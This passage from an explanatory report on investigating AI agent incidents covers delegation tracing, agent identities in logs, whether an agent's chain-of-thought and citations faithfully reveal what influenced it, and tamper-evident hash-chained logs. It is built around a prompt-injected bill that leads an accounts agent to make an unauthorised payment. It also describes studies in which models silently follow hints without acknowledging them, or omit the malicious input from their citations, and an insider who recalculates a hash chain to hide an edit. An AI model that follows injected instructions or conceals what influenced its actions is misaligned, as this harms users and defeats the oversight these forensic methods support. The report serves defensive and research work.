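Grouping by trace found only 6% of a typical delegation's actions in W1 and 4% in W3. This follows largely from how the simulation works. If a delegation has 35 unconnected parts, one trace can usually hold only a few percent of its actions. The result shows how poorly this method can work when tasks fragment, but not how often real tasks fragment that much. Mishra and Sharad describe their settings as a stress test and don't claim the settings are typical.

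The ambiguity figures are hard to interpret. Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the records, so it shouldn't depend on the method, yet it differs greatly between B0 and B2. Low ambiguity also doesn't mean a correct answer, since B0 scored a perfect 1 on W1 while missing 94% of a typical delegation's actions.

The paper's discussion is also inconsistent with its results table. It attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to B0 and the recall of 0.79 to B2, but the table lists both under B1. If the table is right, B2 found every action in at least 95% of delegations, which seems to weaken the case for a new format. But recall doesn't account for actions a method includes by mistake. If a delegation had 20 actions and B2 put them in a group of 500, recall would be 1 although 480 of the actions belonged elsewhere. Mishra and Sharad don't report how many wrong actions each group contained,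 so whether B2's groups would be good enough for an investigator can't be judged from this experiment.

The CIM scored a perfect 1 on both measures, but only because the gateway supplied the correct identifiers and the test counted only events that went through the gateway. The simulation sent about 80% of tool calls through it, so the CIM's average recall would have been nearer 0.8 if the test had counted the rest. The sub-agent workflow was also easier than intended. Each delegation produced a single connected trace, so the workflow didn't test the broken traces that make parent links valuable.

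A smaller test used real tool calls, with 50 runs of each workflow and about 70,000 events in all. The CIM increased the size of an event from 341 to 588 bytes, which adds about 2.5 gigabytes for every ten million events. It added 0.29 milliseconds or less to 95% of calls, which hardly matters next to a model call that takes seconds. Searches took about as long as before but were simpler to write. By Mishra and Sharad's own count, answering typical questions took 1 to 3 operations instead of 5 to 14.

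Both authors work for Splunk, Cisco's log-analysis company, which has a commercial interest in firms collecting better logs. A trial by an outside group on a firm's real records would be more persuasive, especially if it measured wrong inclusions.

### Whether a task identifier would be enough

Mishra and Sharad argue against the simpler solution of putting a session or task identifier on every event, because sub-agents on other systems start their own sessions and retries can create several sessions for one delegation. A flat identifier also can't show that one delegation came from another.

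This is a good argument against session identifiers, which software usually creates for each conversation or run. It is weaker against a task identifier that a firm sets once and passes to every sub-agent, because that identifier would stay the same across retries and new sessions. If the firm also added a parent field to show which task came from which, it would have recreated much of the CIM.

Mishra and Sharad also argue that a field called `delegation_id` is not enough without rules for who may issue it, how it relates to a real person and what a missing value means. This seems right, because if two teams issue the same identifier for different tasks, a search will mix the tasks without warning. A firm with one agent, no sub-agents and one session per request could probably manage with session identifiers.

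The experiments don't settle the question because they never test a carefully managed task identifier by itself. In an earlier part of the paper, B1 means grouping by session or task identifier, and B2 means a delegation identifier without the CIM's rules. The experiments instead use these labels for time windows and the combined method.

A firm may not need a new logging system to carry delegation identifiers. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) builds on the non-identifiability result and proposes sending delegation links through existing tracing tools, including OpenTelemetry's baggage. Baggage passes extra values along with a request but, like the trace context, is not authenticated, so the receiving gateway would have to verify the identifier before using it.

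Standard security logs may take longer to record delegations of authority. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a common format for security events, added AI fields in March 2026. The additions that AWS highlights cover models, token use and message roles, but none identifies a delegation.

### Actions the gateway misses

Like any gateway log, the CIM misses payments that an agent makes directly. Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the records with a list of the tools the agent is supposed to use, since a tool with no events might indicate a bypass. This is a weak signal because the task may not have needed that tool, and an agent that made nine payments through the gateway and a tenth directly would leave no obvious gap.

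An insider could also divide a suspicious task among many delegations. Mishra and Sharad describe someone who reads ten sensitive documents under ten delegations and shares them under an eleventh. The actions under any single delegation would look harmless. A search for everything the same person delegated would bring the actions together, unless the person used a colleague's account.

### Agent identities in logs

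A delegation record is useful only if the identities in it are right. The table shows four common ways for an agent to sign in to a payment service and what the service could log for each.

| How the agent signs in | Who the log can name | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the user's own account | The user | Whether the user or the agent paid |
| With an account that several agents share | The shared account | Which agent paid, and for whom |
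| With its own identity | The agent | Which user it was working for |
| On the user's behalf, with both identities | The user and the agent | Which of the user's tasks it was doing |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends the last arrangement. The agent presents an access token, a piece of data that shows a service what the holder may do, and the token names the user and the agent separately. This arrangement is clearly the best of the four for an investigator. But if one user gives the same agent two tasks, both tokens can contain the same two names, so the investigator still needs a delegation identifier to tell the tasks apart.

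Many firms use weaker arrangements. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 43% said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% said their organisations let agents operate under human identities, and 68% said their organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so readers should treat the exact percentages with some caution.

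#### Amazon

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* advises firms to give agents their own identities and warns against letting them use shared accounts or human credentials. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* announced tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

Even if a firm follows AWS's examples, some logs may not identify both the user and the agent. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how to exchange a user's token for one that works with Salesforce, a customer database service. The example sets the "actor token", which would identify the agent, to "None". Salesforce can then apply the user's permissions, but its log may record only the user and the connected application.

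For access to AWS's own database, the same walkthrough names every session `agent-user-session` and tags it with the user's department. These settings keep Sales staff out of Finance's records, but they don't identify the person who made a request. The firm could put an agent identifier in the session name, as AWS recommends elsewhere, and add a user identifier.

The same token field can identify different parties in different designs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends a design in which `sub` identifies the user and `act` can identify the agent. In one of AWS's alternatives, `sub` identifies the agent and `onBehalfOf` identifies the user. A SIEM rule that treats `sub` as the user would report the agent as a person in that AWS design.

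#### Microsoft

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, separates an agent's blueprint, a template, from the individual agent identities made from it. An agent can also have its own user account. According to Microsoft, the audit log records changes to these accounts as ordinary user events, and a field called `agentType` distinguishes them from changes to people's accounts.

Software that collects these entries through Microsoft's API must send an extra header to receive the `agentType` value for agents' user accounts. A firm whose SIEM connector omits the header could lose the distinction. Agents' sign-ins can appear in any of four logs, so an investigator who searches only one may miss some.

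An accurate log entry can still name the wrong agent. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that a blueprint holds the credentials, while the individual agent identities created from it hold the permissions. Someone who steals a blueprint's credentials may be able to act as any of those agents, and the log would name the agent the thief chose.

#### Google

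Google Cloud gives each agent an identity that, by default, no other agent shares. The identity's certificate lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. Google Cloud says that when an agent acts for a user, the logs show both identities. Its newer documentation distinguishes the user's identity, the agent's identity and the delegated identity that combines them.

If a firm deletes an agent and deploys it again, the replacement gets a new identifier even if its name and code are the same. This prevents the new agent from inheriting old permissions, but an investigator who searches only for the current identifier will miss everything the earlier agent did. A firm should therefore keep a dated list of its agents' identifiers.

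### Delegation through several agents

A chain of agents can lose the link to the original user even when every agent has a valid identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a request that passes through a coordinating agent, a sub-agent, a retrieval agent and a tool. If each logs only its immediate caller and the logs share no identifier, the tool's log traces the request back only to the retrieval agent.

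According to Business Wire, a Cloud Security Alliance survey for the identity company Strata found that 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to "a human or system" in all their environments. *Authorization Architectures* describes the 28% as organisations that can trace actions to a human sponsor. That is a stricter test, so the share that meets it may be lower.

Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor without logs could use signals in the agents' output to work out which agent wrote each part. The passages the auditor assigned to each agent had an overlap score of 0.81 to 0.84 with the passages that agent wrote, where 1 is a perfect match. The method doesn't show how the agents communicated, so it can't replace a record of who delegated the work.

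Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are harder to follow. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records from all three, the user can't tell whose agent made the mistake.

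*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) proposes that users' software, agents and services each keep records linked by a shared context that includes identity and delegation. The May version contains sample records. A delegation record lists who delegated authority, who received it, the permissions and the expiry time, and another type of record shows each change in permissions. Together, these records would let an investigator work out what an agent was allowed to do at a given time, even if someone later changed its permissions.

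In the sample records, one agent acts with permission to write to a calendar, then gives a sub-agent permission to send email. None of the records shows where the first agent got the email permission. This is probably an oversight in the illustration, but an investigator might look for the same gap in a real log, where it could mean that a record was missing or that the agent had granted authority it didn't have.

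The proposal is still an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Kühlewind's request for a meeting about forming a working group, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), has been marked "Declined" since 6 July. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no standard ensures that logs from three organisations in a chain are consistent or even have compatible formats. Until one does, a firm could contractually require its partners to record its delegation identifier and supply the matching log entries on request.

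## What an agent's own explanation is worth as evidence

Traces, policy decision logs and delegation records can show what the accounts agent did and on whose authority, but not why it chose the account ending 7302. The agent's own words seem the obvious place to look. A trace may hold three kinds:

- Recorded reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes before it calls a tool or replies. For the payment it might read, "The supplier has changed banks, so I should use the new account."
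- A later explanation is anything the model writes about an action afterwards, such as its reply to the user or its answer to an investigator.
- A citation is a label with which the model names one of its inputs as a source, such as `in-3` for the bill.

The model generates all three as text, so none of them is a record of the computation that led to the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, calls a link "declared" if it rests only on the agent's own statement, and treats declared links as the weakest kind.

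An explanation that an investigator requests the next day is especially easy to overrate. The model knows about the payment only from the text that the software puts back into its context, which may not include the original reasoning. According to OpenAI, its models before GPT-5.6 don't carry over reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 models do if it is available. Without that reasoning, a model has only the bill, the payment and the question to work from, and it could write a sensible explanation that has nothing to do with what happened.

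### What model providers let customers record

A firm can store reasoning only if the model provider returns it, whatever the content settings in the firm's tracing library. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and returns a summary only if the customer asks for one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini 2.5 and 3 as of May 2026. Gemini's summaries can be empty even when the customer has turned them on.

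Other models return more of their reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a field that contains the chain of thought itself. A firm that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can also keep the full text of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises companies that host its open-weight models to return raw reasoning unless a request excludes it.

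| Model | Readable reasoning by default | Readable reasoning on request | Full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 5 and later | None | Summary | Encrypted |
| OpenAI's hosted models | None | Summary, on models that support it | Encrypted or held by OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 (May 2026) | None | Summary, sometimes empty | Encrypted |
| DeepSeek in thinking mode | Full text | Full text | Readable |
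| gpt-oss, if the host follows OpenAI's advice | Full text | Full text | Readable |

Defaults can also change when a firm changes models. Claude Opus 4.6 returns summaries by default when thinking is on, but Opus 5.5 returns an empty field. If a firm upgraded its accounts agent and didn't change this setting, it could stop collecting summaries without seeing an error. The firm can't rely on asking the agent to write out its reasoning in its reply, because several current Claude models may refuse.

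The firm can't read the encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, but it is worth storing because the model can use it to continue that reasoning if an investigator replays the run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that these models' reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If an investigator replays the run from another account, Anthropic's service drops the reasoning and the request still succeeds. The investigator could then mistake the behaviour of an agent without its earlier reasoning for that of the original agent.

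### Whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer

Reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects what influenced the model's output. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs with hints. A few of those switches may have happened by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's role.

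When a hint influenced a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases on average, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, and 35.5% when it claimed that the model had given the same answer before.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young's alternative method, which started with a search for telltale phrases, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while the judging model gave 53.9%, probably because models often mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's view as a reason for their answer. An investigator of the payment could also mistake a mention for an acknowledgment if the agent's reasoning mentions the bill but doesn't say that the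 account number came from it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues had found lower acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The two DeepSeek-R1 figures therefore don't show that reasoning became more faithful in a year.

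Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for hint-related words. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a multiple-choice answer has little room for it. Either way, a firm that keeps only the final answers loses most of these mentions.

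*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the misdirected payment. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with clues to the user's views. They put the same clue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some clues stated the view directly, while others left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history.

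One study measured how often an answer followed the user's view and how often the reasoning recorded a decision to do so. If half of the answers follow the user's view and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20%, of all answers follow the user's view with no record of that decision in the reasoning.

All 15 models silently followed the clue more often when it came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The fraudster's hidden line also reached the accounts agent through a tool, so the agent's reasoning may be less likely to record the decision to follow it. The comparison is imperfect, because a hint about someone's politics is subtler than an instruction to use a new account number.

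Gema and colleagues then instructed the models to attribute relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed clues in user messages without saying so, which is not a real improvement. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

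Reading a model's reasoning also helped monitors only slightly. Gema and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as a monitor to detect answers that models had tailored to the user. Given the conversation, the answer and the reasoning, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time. The reasoning added one or two percentage points when the clue about the user was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the clue came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points from the reasoning in both settings.

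Both studies used open-weight models, whose full reasoning researchers can read. An investigator working with a hosted model usually has only a summary of its reasoning, which may omit details.

### Whether the reasoning drives the action

An agent's written reasoning can omit an influence and still affect what the agent does next. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a test in which an agent had to respect locks on files. When the agent wrote its own reasoning, it never moved a locked file. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with text written for an otherwise identical case in which the file was unlocked. The agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases with Qwen3-8B and in 41 of 104 with Qwen3.5-9B. It had moved files that were actually unlocked about as often, in 45 and 41 cases, so the written reasoning largely determined the action for these two small models.

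Other results suggest that this depends on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model needed it to perform well. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Paying a bill requires little reasoning, so the accounts agent's reasoning may have affected its action less than it would have in a hard calculation. This is a guess, since none of these tests involved payments.

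Asking for more explanation may produce more text without making it more informative. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 100 short texts as positive or negative. When the prompt asked the model to justify every step, it wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the share of steps that were necessary for the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. If a firm requires its agent to justify each payment, a longer justification isn't necessarily better evidence.

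### Checking an agent's citations

An agent's citations seem easier to check than its reasoning, because a citation label either refers to a particular record or doesn't. But an investigator can check this only if the firm kept the link between the label and the record. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests what AI readers do when that link is missing.

Yun and colleagues used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank for testing prompt injection. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a short account of the action and list the labels of the inputs it relied on. The researchers applied a fixed rule to 96 runs, half of them from attack tests, to choose one action and one value from each, such as a recipient's account number. The rule found a suitable value in 64 runs.

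They asked three questions about each value:

1. Did it appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier outside records contained it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite for the action?

Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the labels that the agent cited, and m the table that matches each label to a record. The answer to the third question is the set of records that both contain the value and appear among the citations:

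H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}

A reader can answer without m if no earlier record contains the value or if the agent cited nothing. That was true in 36 of the 64 cases. In the other 28, the reader needed the table.

#### The bill-payment case

In one case, the agent read a bill that contained the recipient's account, `UK12345678901234567890`. In its next action, the agent sent money to that account and cited `in-3` as its source. Yun and colleagues prepared two packets of evidence with the same bill and payment, but only one included the table that matched `in-3` to the bill.

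Neither packet included the user's request, so the right answer to the first question was that the evidence didn't settle it. Both packets showed that the bill contained the account number, which answered the second. For the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "the bill" with both packets. Its answer was true both times, but its status as evidence changed:

- With the table, it was a supported finding, a definite answer that the supplied records justify.
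- Without the table, it was a correct guess. It matched the complete record but relied on a link that the reader couldn't see.
- If Sonnet had declined to answer without the table, that would have been a justified abstention. The supplied records didn't settle the question, even though the complete record did.

#### What the two readers did

Sonnet and GPT-5.6-Luna each read all 64 cases with and without the table. These are their results for the third question in the 28 cases that needed it.

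| Reader | Table supplied | Justified abstentions | Supported findings | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that matched the complete record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Some rows total less than 28 because an answer can be wrong without making an unsupported claim, for example by leaving out one of two sources.

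Without the table, Sonnet correctly located the value in earlier records in all 64 cases, but it made unsupported claims about the citation in 26 of 28. Those claims were right in 22 of the 26 cases (85%). A reader who assumed that the agent always cited a record containing the value would be right about as often, in 24 of the 28 cases (86%), but would miss the cases where the agent cited something else, which an investigator most needs to catch.

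An agent's citations can leave out the malicious document behind an attack. In separate tests with 54 attacks, Yun and colleagues saw four runs in which the agent took an unauthorised action, all with GPT-5.4 mini on one bill-payment task. In all four, the agent's citations for the first such action omitted the input that carried the attack. Four runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

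A test that checks only whether answers are true would miss most of the table's value. Across all 64 cases, Sonnet's answers matched the complete record 46 times without the table and 49 times with it. The supplied evidence justified 26 of Sonnet's answers without the table and 49 with it, counting justified abstentions. For Luna, the number of justified answers rose from 38 to 49.

Agreement between the readers didn't show that an answer was supported either. In 11 cases without the table, both gave the same true but unsupported answer. A firm that has two models check each other's findings could therefore mistake a shared guess for confirmation.

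Even with the table, each reader gave 15 answers out of 64 that the evidence didn't justify. A simple program that searched the records for the value and looked up labels in the table got every case right and abstained when the table was missing. For these questions, an investigator should use such a program instead of a language model.

In a related experiment, Yun and colleagues tested whether the agent's written account helped readers find where a value came from. Luna found the right records in 60 of 64 cases with the tool log alone and in 55 with both the log and the account. Sonnet's score went from 64 to 63. These small drops may be due to chance, but the results showed no sign that the account helped.

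The study used a single simulated bank with 13 tasks and had no human investigators. Yun and colleagues removed the table on purpose, so the results don't show how often real logs lack one.

### Supporting evidence and influencing events

A properly linked citation shows that the agent named the bill as its source, but not that the bill justified the payment or caused it. Wang and colleagues distinguish between justifying an action, which they call support, and causing it, which they call influence.

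Evidence supports a conclusion if it gives good reason to accept that conclusion. Anyone can assess this by comparing the evidence with the conclusion, without knowing how the agent worked. An event influenced an action if the action would have been different without the event. The fraudster's hidden line probably influenced the $4,200 payment but didn't justify it. The supplier file, which lists the account ending 1180, was evidence against the payment but had no influence on it because the agent never opened the file.

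Wang and colleagues also distinguish links by how they entered the record. An "instrumented" link comes from the software that ran the agent, such as a log entry showing that `send_payment` received the account ending 7302. A person or model adds an "inferred" link afterwards. The claim that the hidden line caused the payment is usually an inferred link, because a log can show that the agent read the line but not what it would have done without it. If the claim rests only on the agent's own statement, the link is "declared".

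An investigator can test whether the hidden line influenced the agent by removing it and running the agent again several times, since runs vary. If the agent paid 7302 in 18 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it, that would be much stronger evidence than anything the agent wrote. The new runs should start where the agent reads the bill, because GPT-6.2 drops any earlier reasoning that came after an edited passage, and Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error by default in that case.

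An investigator can often trace an account number more easily by searching the agent's input for it. A model is very unlikely to produce a fraudster's full account number by chance, so if the number appears in the bill and nowhere else in the input, the bill was almost certainly its source, whatever the agent wrote. If an email in the same run also contained the number, the search can't show which of the two the agent used.

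### What an investigator can infer and what to store

The agent's reasoning is a useful lead, even when it is only a summary. If it mentions the supplier's new bank account, an investigator can infer that the claim had reached the model by then, and can search the model's inputs for the source. The reasoning may also reveal a misunderstanding that the tool calls don't show.

If the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the hidden line, the investigator can't infer that the line had no effect. The investigator also can't tell from a plausible explanation whether the cause was prompt injection or an honest error. If the agent writes that the user supplied the new account, the investigator should check the user's original request, not a document that quotes or imitates the user.

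To make these checks possible, a firm should store:

- the user's request in its original words, and where each other input came from
- every tool call and result, in order and with its content
- the agent's reasoning, explanations and citations, marked as generated text, with a note if the reasoning is a summary
- a table for each run that matches every citation label to a record, since `in-3` can mean a different document in another run.

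The record should also show whether the agent cited nothing, the citation field is missing, or somebody removed the field before sharing the log. Yun and colleagues treat these as different findings because only an empty citation list shows that the agent named no source.

When the firm sends a shortened trace to its bank or an outside investigator, it should include the table with the records. Each finding should also note which records the investigator had at the time, since later records may support what was only a guess. If the agent's software never recorded what `in-3` referred to, the investigator should report the citation as unresolved, even if the bill is the obvious candidate.

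## How records are protected from alteration, leakage and early deletion

An insider who helped the fraudster would want to change or delete the records that explain the $4,200 payment, and a thief would want to read the bank details and passwords in them. The firm's own clean-up jobs may also delete a record before anyone knows that it matters.

Careful reading is a poor way to find alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 agent records, then asked readers to judge whether each altered copy and each original had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Three people also read each copy, and their majority vote was less accurate, flagging 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

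### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice for agent logs, produces a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits. The same text always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the text gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

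hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value h₀, such as 64 zeros.

Suppose an insider changes the account in record 3 of the payment run from the one ending 7302 to the supplier's real account, so that the payment looks correct. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four digits.

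| Record | Content | Hash in the log | Hash recalculated after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 09:14:02, run starts | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | 09:14:04, agent reads the bill | 07f9 | 07f9 |
| 3 | 09:14:07, agent pays $4,200 to the account ending 7302 (now 1180) | d2e8 | 5b30 |
| 4 | 09:14:09, payment tool returns "success" | 6c15 | e9a7 |
| 5 | 09:14:11, agent replies to the user | 93bd | 18f4 |

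Anyone with the log can recalculate the chain from the start. The first two hashes match, but record 3 now hashes to 5b30 instead of d2e8, so someone must have changed that record or its hash.

### Why someone else must hold the latest hash

The insider can replace d2e8 with 5b30. The mismatch then moves to record 4, because 6c15 was computed from the old hash of record 3. If the insider also recalculates records 4 and 5, the whole chain is consistent again and ends in 18f4. This takes a computer almost no time and requires only write access to the log. Nobody can detect the change unless they noted the old final hash, 93bd.

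That person should be outside the insider's control and should also note the number of records. If the insider deletes records 4 and 5, the first three still form a valid chain, but the log is two records short.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain on a simulated log of 10,000 events by editing one record at each of ten positions. Checking the chain exposed nine of the edits but missed the one to the final record, because their design stores each record's hash in the next record and the final record has none after it. The test was fairly easy to pass, since the simulated attacker didn't recalculate the later hashes.

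They then forked the log by writing two different continuations of it, as a dishonest operator might do to show one version to a bank and another to an auditor. Checking the chains exposed none of the ten forks because each version was a valid chain, but comparing the versions with externally published hashes exposed all ten.

Bindschaedler and colleagues published their hashes on a public blockchain but acknowledge that this is often unnecessary. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say a timestamping service or a public log may be better for two companies that already trust the same auditor. They recommend a blockchain when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. For the accounts firm, sending its outside auditor the latest hash every evening would probably be enough.

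A hash stored outside the firm protects only the records that existed when the firm sent it, so an insider can still rewrite newer ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a hash after every 100 events, which means every 100 seconds for an agent that produces one event per second. An accounts agent that produces 100 events a day would leave some records exposed for a day. An agent that produces few events should therefore send its hashes on a timer.

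### Merkle trees

To check record 3 against the final hash of a chain, the bank would need every later record, including payments it has no reason to see. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, remains.

In a log of eight records, the firm can prove that record 3 belongs to the log with three hashes:

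- the hash of record 4
- the combined hash of records 1 and 2
- the combined hash of records 5 to 8.

The bank hashes record 3 itself, combines the result with these three hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the root it already holds, without ever seeing the other seven records.

In a Merkle tree, doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A million records need 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and with SHA-256 these take up 640 bytes. Checking a record in the middle of a million-record hash chain would take about 500,000 hash calculations. *Right to History* (2026) cites research by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. It also cites Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that identify websites, which already uses Merkle trees for billions of entries.

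Chains and trees work well together. Bindschaedler and colleagues build one tree for every 100 events and then chain the roots:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the root of batch t, and Rₜ is the published 32-byte value. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the remaining records.

### What a verified log can't prove

If the hash chain is valid and matches the hash the firm sent to an outside party, nobody has changed the records it covers since the firm sent that hash. The agent's software may still have missed events or recorded them inaccurately.

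Zhao proves the point about missing events by comparing two possible histories. Applied to payments, the first history is one in which the agent makes two payments that follow the rules and logs both. In the second, it also makes a third payment that breaks the rules, but doesn't log it. The log, its signatures and the outside hash are identical in both histories, so an auditor who has only these must reach the same verdict in both. Whether the auditor decides that every payment followed the rules or that one broke them, the verdict would be wrong in one of the histories, so the auditor can correctly conclude only that the evidence is inconclusive.

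Adding signatures or more outside hashes wouldn't help, since those would also be identical. Only an independent record, such as the bank's statement, would reveal the third payment. This weakness matters only when the log is used to clear the firm. One authentic record of a payment above the $5,000 limit would disprove a claim that every payment stayed within it, even if half the log were missing.

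Dai and colleagues built a second record of this kind for coding agents. Their logger ran outside the harness, copied everything that passed between the harness and the model, and listed every program that started and every file that changed. By comparing this record with the harness's own, they caught all 28 falsified runs whose hash chains had verified. In a later test, using comparison rules fixed beforehand, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in that test matched the logger's copies exactly.

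An outside record can still contain false information. In another test, Dai and colleagues changed a failing software test's output to a pass before it reached the harness, the model or the copy of their traffic. The false result entered the outside record and misled a language model that read it. The list of programs included each program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if a faulty payment tool returned "success" without sending money, every copy of the agent's traffic would contain the false result, and only the bank's records would show that no money was sent.

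Few agents come with a second, independent record. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that 13 kept no record an outsider could check. The other three kept only a log written by the framework's own software.

### Current tools and their cost

Halo-record is an open-source package by Brian Kuan that adds a hash chain to an existing agent, in the simplest case with one line of code. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes the August version as about 5,300 lines of Python that record tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It can also import OpenTelemetry spans and gateway logs, and it labels each record with its source. The label matters because the chain protects imported records only against changes made after import.

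In the *halo-record* documentation, Kuan recommends an outside witness that holds only the number of records and the latest hash. Kuan argues that a witness the customer trusts can prove the log is complete. This claim is too strong by Zhao's argument, because a witness can expose the deletion of a record it has already counted, but not an event that never entered the chain. Kuan hopes to fund the project with a paid witness service, and told Zorz that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

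The documentation gives no figures for delay or storage, but Bindschaedler and colleagues measured both for their own system. Their summary gives the added overhead as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, although according to their results table these are totals. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. A million events would therefore need about 240 megabytes more storage than plain logging.

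The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to finish a batch and sign its root, but this is still short compared with a model call. The events were mostly simulated, but a check with 38 events from real coding runs also showed a small increase of 14 microseconds.

Publishing the hashes of 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, at the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. Merkle trees use few computing resources, even on small machines. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a throughput of more than 130,000 device records per second with under 5 megabytes of memory. Expense and computing load are therefore weak reasons to leave a log unprotected, at least if the firm avoids the most expensive ways of publishing hashes.

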